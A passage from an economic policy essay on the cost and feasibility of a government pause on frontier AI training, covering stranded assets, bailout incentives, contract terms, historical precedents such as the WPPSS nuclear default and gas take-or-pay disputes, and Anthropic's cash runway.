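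Dewatripont and Maskin found that spreading credit among many lenders can create this commitment not to refinance. If the first lender has run out of money, it has to bring in a second and share the returns. It then has less reason to supervise the project closely, so the project is worth less, and refinancing it may no longer be profitable. AI debt is widely spread, which should make private lenders better able to refuse further funding. A government can act as the single lender with ample funds, though the Bank of England noted that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to shocks.

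American officials have said they would refuse to bail out AI companies. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government backstop could help finance AI chips, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout and that other companies would replace any frontier developer that failed.

That promise is easier to believe about one company than about all of them. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) describes the same problem in banking. A regulator can let one bank fail because healthy banks can buy it, but when many fail together, too few healthy banks are left to buy them, and the regulator bails them out. This gives banks a reason to take the same risks as one another. A pause that bankrupted several neoclouds at once would leave few buyers for their chips, so Sacks's argument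 would no longer apply.

Owners who think the state will cover their losses from a pause have less reason to fight one, but the state has more reason to avoid it. However, a government could rescue the owners without letting them resume training. If it paid the full cost of 10 gigawatts of idle chips, at the $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt given earlier, it would spend $100 billion to $150 billion a year. That is the most it would pay for that much capacity, and it would pay less for any chips that were put to other uses.

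### The comparison with fossil fuels

Economists have developed the theory of stranded assets most fully for climate policy. *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (Unruh, 2000) argued that technologies and institutions develop together and protect each other. Cheap electricity from fossil fuels raised demand, regulators approved new power plants to meet it, and the plants made electricity cheaper still. Engineers, unions, lenders and government departments came to depend on this system for their work. A better technology then had to displace all of them as well as the power plants.

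*All or Nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models a government that announces a carbon tax and investors who can foresee whether it will enforce it. If investors build despite the announcement, enforcing the tax would ruin them, and a government that cares enough about their losses will set the tax to zero. Investors who expect this will build. If they expect the government to enforce the tax, they build nothing, so no assets are stranded. Only these two extremes are stable in the model. Which one occurs depends on the lobbying power of people who own land and fossil resources, and lobbying by the energy companies themselves has no effect.

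A made-up example shows how this might apply to AI. Investors can spend 40 on data centers that will earn 70. A ban on training would prevent 50 of harm to the public. If the government imposes the ban before anyone builds, the country gives up a profit of 30, so the ban is worthwhile. If it waits until the investors have spent their 40, the ban destroys the whole 70, which is more than the harm it prevents. Investors who expect this have a reason to build quickly.

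The example so far assumes that a data center is useless if it can't train models. Suppose instead that it could earn 45 by serving customers. Investors would then build it for the customers alone, so the ban would cost 25 whether it came before or after construction, and the government would have no reason to change its mind. If serving customers brought in only 15, the ban would cost 55 after construction, and the government would abandon it. In this example, the government keeps the ban as long as the permitted uses earn more than 20.

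The most important difference between coal plants and AI chips is that a chip that stops training can still run models for customers, while a coal plant can do little except burn coal. This difference matters less if the whole industry moves its chips to inference at once and drives down the price of inference.

AI chips also have much shorter lives than coal plants. Suppose a company owns chips that last four years and bought the same number each year. If the government gave two years' notice of a ban, 70% of the chips' remaining life would be used up before the ban began. For coal plants with 40-year lives and evenly spread ages, the figure would be about 10%. Notice would therefore spare the owners of existing chips most of their losses. But a government worried about a model that might appear within months could not wait two years, and investors who doubted the notice would keep buying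 chips in the meantime. Notice would also help less with buildings and power connections, which last for decades, though these are easier to use for something else.

Governments have sometimes stranded assets deliberately. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors offline, and that summer it passed a law to close all the others by 2022. Ten years later it agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion. When it legislated an end to coal power in 2020, it promised lignite companies €4.35 billion. The companies' sunk spending did not prevent either phase-out, but it made both more expensive for the government, and investors who had expected compensation were right.

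### What a law can do that a promise cannot

One argument for a legal pause is that it would also stop a developer's competitors, so the developer would have less reason to fear losing customers to them. Because a pause hurts a fast-growing developer mainly through lost ground and forgone growth, a law might reduce *C* by more than the buildout has added to *S*.

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued that solving this kind of coordination problem is one of the basic jobs of a state. He was more hopeful about domestic regulation than international agreements, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". A national law does not bind foreign developers, so lawmakers would still face Bessent's objection that China will not pause.

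In response to this objection, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. The US could resume if China came too close. If the estimate is right, a pause by the US alone could last about as long as it takes for Anthropic's commitments to become hard to pay without growth.

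The group thought the US government could require a pause now with very little preparation. The simplest version would let companies run compute only to serve outside customers and make them leave the rest idle. A milder version would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A third proposal would idle no chips, but would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

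The group designed the customer quotas to let companies keep earning, but companies might not earn enough at first. Suppose a developer uses 25 units of compute to serve customers and 75 for research, which is roughly Anthropic's split. If 70% of the compute in use had to serve customers, the developer could run those 25 units and about 11 more for research, but would have to idle the other 64 until demand grew. Using all 100 units would require 2.8 times as much customer demand. At Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate, that would take about eight months, and probably longer without new models to attract customers. A government could avoid most of this waste by raising the quota gradually.

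### Whether a legal pause would excuse payment

A law might also release developers from some of their bills. A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing while an event outside its control prevents it. These clauses often list government orders as such events, but they often don't excuse payments. A change-of-law clause sets who bears the cost when a new law makes a contract more expensive or impossible to carry out. It may let the parties change the price, renegotiate or leave the contract. Even without such a clause, American courts can sometimes excuse a party if obeying a government order makes performance impracticable.

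It is unclear whether a ban on training would excuse a developer from its chip contracts, because the ban would not stop it from paying for chips or using them to serve customers. A bankruptcy court in Chicago faced a similar question in *Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020). Illinois had closed restaurants' dining rooms during the pandemic but still allowed takeaway. The restaurant's lease excused either side if government orders hindered its performance, but not for lack of money. The judge excused most of the rent but ruled that the tenant still owed at least 25%, because it could have used the kitchen, which took up about a quarter of the space.

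By that reasoning, a developer with a similar clause might get relief for the research compute that the law made unusable, except for any it could have made available to customers, but a developer whose clause excluded payments would get nothing. Many courts made tenants pay full rent during the pandemic, so *Hitz* shows only that a broadly worded clause can provide relief.

Little is public about how AI contracts treat a change in the law, partly because Anthropic redacted much of the agreements it filed. The reported terms are unfavorable to developers. For example, Anthropic can cancel its contract with Amazon only if Amazon seriously breaches it, and a government ban on training would not be such a breach.

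Excusing an AI developer from its cloud payments during a pause would pass the loss on to the cloud company and perhaps to its lenders. A contract clause that readily excused developers would make them less hostile to a legal pause, but it would also bring the losses closer to the bondholders whom central banks worry about. Congress would have to choose who paid, and could do so in the law imposing the pause, for instance by delaying payments along the whole chain from developer to lender instead of canceling the developer's payments.

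### Large sites and few suppliers

The buildout makes a pause more expensive, but it may also make one easier to enforce. Carlsmith noted that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Inspectors can easily find a two-gigawatt campus, and a few companies own most of the sites that matter.

Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. The AI Futures Project would send in auditors with access similar to that of senior employees, and protect whistleblowers. It also anticipated that a company could evade the rules by selling compute to a friendly customer, having the customer generate training data, and buying the data back. It would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on records of what their customers do. It thought that auditors and heavy penalties would be enough within one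 country, but that an agreement between countries would need monitoring equipment on the chips or networks and a way to find hidden data centers.

Large sites carry a further risk if construction continues during a pause. The group warned that compute that nobody was using to improve AI could accumulate during a long international agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use all of it at once, and progress might be faster than if they had never stopped. A government could prevent this by limiting construction too, but that would do more damage to the investors and builders it was trying to spare.

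### Voters who want less building

Public opinion is strongest on data center construction. Lichtenberg reported in May 2026 that local opposition had blocked or stalled at least 48 American data center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Developers canceled 25 projects that year, up from six in 2024, and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. A Gallup survey found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. Politicians had proposed construction moratoriums in over a dozen states, and Prince George's County in Maryland had stopped data center development.

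Voters who oppose data centers complain about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks, so they would not necessarily support a ban on training, which could leave every local data center running. The opposition has also had limited success against the largest companies. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later. Blocked projects came to between 8% and 20% of one year's capital spending.

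Still, local opposition weakens the idea that every new data center adds to the political pressure against a slowdown, because some of the people living nearby will want a slowdown. Each project they stop also leaves less sunk investment for a later government to worry about, and a company that has not started building has much less to seek compensation for.

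## When firms have walked away, and what keeps a pause affordable

Since the start of 2025, several AI companies have also chosen to give up data center projects, without much visible damage. If past spending and signed deals bound them as tightly as the strong version of the argument holds, doing so would have been ruinously expensive. However, they mostly backed out of spending they had promised rather than abandoning money they had already spent.

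### Data centers that changed hands

A data center lease usually comes in stages. Zitron explains in *Power Cut* that a tenant may first sign a letter of intent, which may or may not be binding, and then a statement of qualifications, which sets the terms of the lease and often prompts the landowner to start building. Analysts at TD Cowen said these statements had almost always turned into leases.

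In February 2025 Microsoft stopped converting preliminary agreements into data center leases. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) cites a TD Cowen report that the company had also canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire and dropped several deals of about 100 megawatts each. A month later TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had abandoned 2 gigawatts of projects over six months. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* specifies that these were pending leases, and that Microsoft had also canceled or deferred some existing ones. Zitron estimated that the company had 6 to 7 gigawatts of capacity at the time, so the abandoned projects were equivalent to almost a third of its capacity.

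Microsoft had probably spent little on most of these sites. It may have lost deposits or paid fees, but the landlords soon found other tenants. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reported that Google took over capacity abroad and Meta in the US. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more space than it expected to need, mainly because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. Microsoft did not confirm this, and kept to its plan to spend $80 billion that fiscal year. Zitron concluded that Microsoft no longer believed in the growth of generative AI, but its later spending has contradicted this.

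Microsoft had already started building at one site, a $3.3 billion campus in Wisconsin. It paused parts of the project but said it would still finish the first phase, which fits the earlier theory about half-finished projects.

OpenAI withdrew from a bigger project in March 2026, a planned expansion of its campus with Oracle in Abilene, Texas. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that the talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered taking the site, but Microsoft got it. O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. The withdrawal did not affect the eight buildings already finished or under construction for OpenAI and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*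 projects that the site OpenAI turned down will have cost $25.5 billion by the end of 2027, nearly all of it still unspent when OpenAI left.

OpenAI also lowered its overall plans, but by less than the headline totals suggest. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*, describes a cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, which he attributes to investors' doubts about the company's spending. But the $1.4 trillion covered eight years, according to Fortune (2025), whereas the $600 billion runs only to 2030. If the original spending had been spread evenly, it would have come to about $875 billion by 2030, which makes the cut about 30% rather than the 57% implied by the two totals. The cut was smaller still if OpenAI had expected to pay most of the money in the later years.

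Nvidia has also scaled back its commitments to OpenAI. The two companies had announced a $100 billion investment, but Nvidia's chief executive said that the $30 billion it had put in might be its last investment before OpenAI went public. In August 2026 Nvidia reduced a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The smaller guarantee covers only a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts out of 8, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). The maximum guarantee per gigawatt fell only from $31 billion to $28 billion, so Nvidia mainly postponed a decision about the remaining capacity.

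These cases suggest that companies can easily back out of much of the spending they announce, at least when another company wants the site. Microsoft and OpenAI got out at little cost because Google, Meta and Microsoft were still building, and the world ended up with about as much compute as it would have had otherwise. If every developer stopped at once, nobody would be there to take over the leases, so these cases are limited evidence about a pause.

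### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lenders can slow the buildout even when companies want to keep going. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related bonds in June 2026 but only about $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. These figures are from Morgan Stanley, as reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. AI companies issued nothing in the US market for bonds with sound credit ratings in September.

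Morgan Stanley gave three reasons for the fall in borrowing: companies had borrowed early in the year, permits and power supplies were delaying construction, and a sharp rise in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. It did not think lenders had run out of money or lost faith, and it expected borrowing to pick up in the fourth quarter. The six largest borrowers had issued about $254 billion in bonds by the end of September. The Bank of England's November estimate of more than $305 billion for the whole year implies at least another $50 billion or so in the fourth quarter, if the two counts cover the same bonds.

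But investors were becoming more selective. Portfolio managers told Reuters in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) that they did not expect the big AI borrowers to default, but that there was too much of the debt and they could not tell how much more was coming. Alphabet had to offer buyers a large concession to complete a bond sale in August. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* reports that the extra interest investors demand on hyperscalers' bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points over the year, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade bonds overall. On $100 billion of new debt, an extra 0.25 points costs $250 million a year, which is too little to stop any of Alphabet's building projects.

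Weaker borrowers had more trouble raising money. The Information reported in *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions. It sold $2.3 billion of 7.875% bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received about $2.27 billion and pays $181 million a year in interest, or 8% of what it received. It also agreed to repay the principal in installments instead of all at the end. All four high-yield data center bonds issued since July sold at a discount, compared with only three of the ten largest in the 12 months before that.

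Oracle's troubles made lenders more nervous. In September it sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that it has agreed to lease. The state land commissioner had rejected part of the plans that summer, and the power supply was late. The notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments but did not cancel the lease; that lease had helped secure about $18 billion in loans from some 20 banks (Peck, 2026, *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*). Oracle's bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar. Higher interest rates, which lower the price of all long bonds, explain some of that discount, but the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default also rose on the news.

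Lenders had reason to read the notice differently. Investors who hold Oracle's own bonds may be glad that Oracle can withhold rent on a building that has not been built yet. The banks that lent against the building want the rent regardless, and people close to the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe it even if the site never got power. Banks later examined the terms of other deals more strictly.

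Lenders can slow scaling, but in 2026 they mostly made it more expensive. By early autumn no major deal had been withdrawn, and one bond manager described a race to bring capacity online in which the cost of finance was secondary. The four biggest spenders put more than $210 billion into capital projects in the same quarter that bond issuance collapsed. Tighter credit hurt small data center developers, some of which were close to the point where interest would consume a project's entire return. It gives no relief to a company already in debt, because existing payments stay the same and only new loans become harder to get.

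### Nuclear plants and gas contracts

Older industries offer better tests, because there the money had been spent and the contracts signed.

In the 1970s, the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, set out to build five nuclear plants for utilities in the northwestern US. Planners expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years. By 1981 demand was growing far more slowly, and the estimated cost of the five plants had risen from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. The agency halted work on plants 4 and 5 that year. It tried and failed to raise money to preserve them unfinished, and abandoned them in January 1982. Neither was more than about a quarter built, but the agency had borrowed $2.25 billion for them.

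The lenders had thought they were safe because eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for plants 4 and 5 whether or not they ever produced power, the strictest form of take-or-pay contract. But in June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to make that promise. The agency's default the next month was the largest municipal bond default in American history at the time. Bondholders sued the agency, its advisers and others, and eventually recovered about $750 million, a third of the principal before counting legal fees and years of lost interest.

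The agency stopped work on plants 1 and 3 in 1982 and 1983, when both were well over half built. It kept them in storage for about a decade before abandoning them too, so only plant 2 ever opened. Bonneville, a federal power agency, had backed the bonds for plants 1 and 3, so its customers kept paying for plants that never ran.

Four of the five plants were not finished, despite the billions of dollars already spent, because finishing them would have cost more than their electricity would be worth. The money already spent mattered only in deciding who would bear the loss, which the courts settled. An unfinished data center is also much better to be left with than an unfinished reactor, which no other business wants.

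American natural gas pipeline companies once faced a situation closer to that of an AI developer with a large compute bill during a pause. After the shortages of the 1970s, they signed long take-or-pay contracts with gas producers, which required them to pay for most of the agreed volume even if they didn't take it. Then a recession and cheaper oil cut demand. The companies' unpaid take-or-pay bills grew from roughly $5 billion at the end of 1983 to more than $9 billion two years later.

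Most pipelines did not pay in full. They went to court, invoked force majeure, or offered producers a lump sum to cancel or rewrite the contract, and producers commonly accepted much less than they had claimed. A producer that insisted on full payment risked bankrupting its customer, and it still had the gas to sell to somebody else. A cloud company whose customer stops paying still has the chips, but it can't sell unused hours of computing later, so it has more reason than a gas producer to settle quickly.

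Regulators first added to the pipelines' losses and then helped to spread them. In 1984 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission freed local gas companies from much of what their contracts obliged them to pay the pipelines, but the pipelines still owed the producers. This left the pipelines with the loss, just as an order excusing AI developers from their cloud bills would leave cloud providers with it. In 1987 the commission let a pipeline pass on part of its settlement costs if it absorbed between a quarter and a half of them. A pipeline that had paid $100 million in settlements and absorbed $25 million could bill its customers another $25 million as a fixed charge and collect the remaining $50 million through a surcharge on gas. Some companies still got into trouble, including Columbia Gas, which went bankrupt in 1991 because of contracts to buy gas at prices far above the market.

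All these companies left because demand was weak or costs were high. New safety rules had made nuclear plants more expensive, but the Washington agency stopped for financial reasons, not because it thought its reactors were dangerous. A company leaving a shrinking market gives up little income, whereas a developer that paused for safety in 2026 would be pausing while customers wanted more. The cases are therefore good evidence that a firm can get out of its obligations and survive, but not that it would want to.

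### What flexibility is worth

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Robert Pindyck and Avinash Dixit, whose model of capacity appeared earlier, argued that a firm facing an irreversible investment and an uncertain future holds something like a financial option. Investing gives up the chance to wait and learn more, so the firm should count the value of that chance as part of the investment's cost.

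Their opening example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. A firm that builds now gets income worth $2,200 on average in today's money, for a gain of $600. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen gains $773 on average. Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more on average.

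Dixit and Pindyck also calculated what a firm would pay for this flexibility. The chance to build a factory either now or next year for $1,980 is worth as much to the firm as the chance to build it now or never for $1,600, so the firm would accept a price up to 24% higher in exchange for the right to wait.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that does not know whether next year's safety tests will let it train its next model. Suppose a year of chips costs 10 under a firm order, or 12 if the developer rents them only when it needs them. If it pauses, chips from the firm order earn 3 from customers. With a probability *p* of pausing, the two choices cost the same when

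10 − 3*p* = 12(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 2/9, or about 22%. A developer that thinks a pause is likelier than that saves money by renting. One that puts the chance at 5% would pay 11.4 on average for the flexible chips and 9.85 for the firm ones. Flexibility then costs it about 16% more, in return for avoiding a loss of 7 in the year it pauses.

Companies whose leaders expect no pause will therefore sign firm contracts, which make a pause expensive. A developer that wanted others to believe its pause commitment could pay the 16%. Many companies have instead paid for the option to grow faster. Fortune reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data center capacity in case demand turned out higher than expected. That spending adds to the bills that would go unpaid in a pause.

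Option value can also keep a firm going when it ought to stop. Dixit and Pindyck showed that if restarting is expensive, an owner will accept losses for some time in case conditions improve. A developer that would lose its research team or its place in the queue for chips during a pause has this reason to keep going, regardless of its debt. It would be more willing to pause if it could keep the team and the chips at low cost until it resumed. The Washington agency could not preserve plants 4 and 5 this way.

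### Terms that make stopping cheaper

Several kinds of contract and financing would lower the cost of a pause. AI companies already use most of them, for ordinary business reasons.

Short notice periods are the simplest way to keep a pause affordable. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, but at full delivery it would still pay about $9 billion before the contract ended. SpaceX has the same right to leave, which makes the arrangement less secure. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic's other short-term compute costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

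Firms that order in stages can leave their largest decisions until later. The Ohio guarantee covers one phase at a time, Meta renews its Hyperion lease every four years, and Anthropic delays ordering chips for the buildings it leases. The risk is that a firm won't have capacity when it wants it. Microsoft, which gave up so much space in 2025, was waiting for late deliveries of capacity in October 2026. No developer is known to have tied its stages to safety results, for example by building the second half of a campus only after a model had passed certain tests. Adding such a condition would be a small change to contracts that already have stages.

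Developers can also raise money by selling shares, which have no repayment date, as Anthropic did in November. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon had earlier put $8.0 billion into notes that are now converting into nonvoting shares. The conversion removes debt that Anthropic might have had to repay, but existing owners give up part of the company's future profits when it issues new shares.

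Anthropic's new shareholders would have trouble forcing it to keep growing, even if they demanded growth as firmly as lenders demand interest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission against shareholders' financial interests, which should make it easier for directors to defend a costly pause in court. Shareholders could still sell their shares, and a low share price would make the next offering more expensive.

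Contracts with customers can also help a firm afford a pause. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, but Kahn reported that the company has been moving businesses onto non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. In June 2026 it was owed about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contracts of this general kind. In return for the commitment, Anthropic charges these customers less per token.

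A right to resell computing capacity would let a paused developer recover part of its bill. xAI owned its data center, so it could lease it to Anthropic. A developer that rents its chips would need its contract to allow resale, and the cloud company might object to competing with its own customer. Suppose a developer with a bill of $5.8 billion a month resold half of its capacity. If it had paused alone and got 60% of what it paid, it would recover about $1.7 billion a month. If everyone had paused and it got 20%, it would recover about $0.6 billion. When a developer pauses alone, resale also creates a safety problem, because the buyer might use the chips to train its own model. A contract could limit the buyer to inference, but this would lower the resale price.

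Cloud contracts could also be modeled on gas contracts that require buyers to pay for a set share of their order even if they don't take it. Scott Masten and Keith Crocker argued in *Efficient Adaptation in Long-Term Contracts* (1985) that this share should depend on what the seller could get for the gas elsewhere. If the seller can easily find another customer, a high share makes the buyer take gas that somebody else values more. By this reasoning, cloud companies with a waiting list for chips could accept a low share, but those building a remote site for one developer could not. If Anthropic had to pay for only 75% of its orders for the coming year, it could save up to $17 billion in a pause. Many gas contracts also let buyers collect later what they paid for but didn't take. A cloud company could similarly credit a paused developer with computing time in later years.

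The most direct remedy would be a clause that suspended payments during a safety pause, but no publicly described AI contract is known to contain one. Suppliers would want to be paid for the risk. If a supplier saw a 10% chance each year of losing six months' rent, it would expect to lose 5% of its income and would have to charge about 5.3% more to compensate. On $69.8 billion, that is about $3.7 billion a year.

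Suppliers would also worry that a developer short of cash would claim a safety problem to delay its payments. The contract could let an outside evaluator decide when a pause had begun, limit its length, and require the developer to repay the money later with interest. Broadcom already accepts a similar delay when it takes Anthropic's notes in place of cash, though the notes carry 9% interest and Anthropic can use them for any reason.

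The supplier's own debt is a harder obstacle. Hyperion's owner can lose only about 11% of a year's cash before it falls short on its debt, and six weeks without rent would cost it 11.5%. Projects like that would need a reserve fund or loans that also let the borrower pay late. Banks were looking for tighter terms after Oracle's notice in September, so the autumn of 2026 would have been a bad time for a developer to ask for such a clause.

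### How long cash would last

A developer with enough cash doesn't need any of these terms for a short pause. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that in the first half of the year its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Anthropic put its cash and short-term investments at the end of September at $131.9 billion.

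Anthropic's compute commitments for the following year were $69.8 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. After September 2027, they rise to an average of about $117 billion a year, or $9.8 billion a month. At those rates, the company could pay its suppliers for about 18 months without earning anything. If the bill stayed at $5.8 billion a month, the money would last almost 23 months.

This comparison leaves out other costs and all of Anthropic's income. The research firm Sacra reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or $5.7 billion a month, and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes pay in shares and noncash donations. These figures imply that costs other than the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill were about $1.5 billion a month. The table assumes these costs stay the same and the pause begins in October 2026. The last column adds the $93.5 billion, before fees,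 from the November share offering.

| Revenue during the pause | Monthly shortfall, first year | Monthly shortfall, later | Cash lasts | Cash lasts with the share offering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $1.7 billion | $5.6 billion | 32 months | 49 months |
| Falls by half | $4.5 billion | $8.4 billion | 21 months | 32 months |
| Stops entirely | $7.3 billion | $11.3 billion | 16 months | 24 months |

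Anthropic could pay its bills for more than a year with no revenue. A pause in training would leave it with much of its revenue, at least at first, so its commitments do not force it to keep scaling during that year. The six-week delay it began in November is much shorter than that.

The estimates could be off in either direction. Payments probably rise gradually through 2030, so using the average overstates the bill for 2028, and some of the conditional contracts might lapse. But Anthropic could lose the Google funding that depends on revenue targets, and some of its cash may already be set aside for other purposes. No board would wait until the cash ran out, because suppliers and staff would start to worry long before then.

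Other developers may be less able to afford a pause. The documents Fortune described in November 2025 projected that OpenAI would use up cash equal to 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027, which would make it depend on new investors even without a pause. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. The same documents projected that Anthropic would use up cash equal to a third of its revenue in 2026, but it had money left over in the first half of the year.

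Nothing reserves Anthropic's cash for a pause, either. It could spend the same $131.9 billion on more compute, which would raise its bills and lower every figure in the table. A developer could prevent this by putting a year of payments into an account it could use only while paused. For Anthropic, that would tie up $69.8 billion, more than half of the cash it had in September, and its rivals could still spend theirs on chips.
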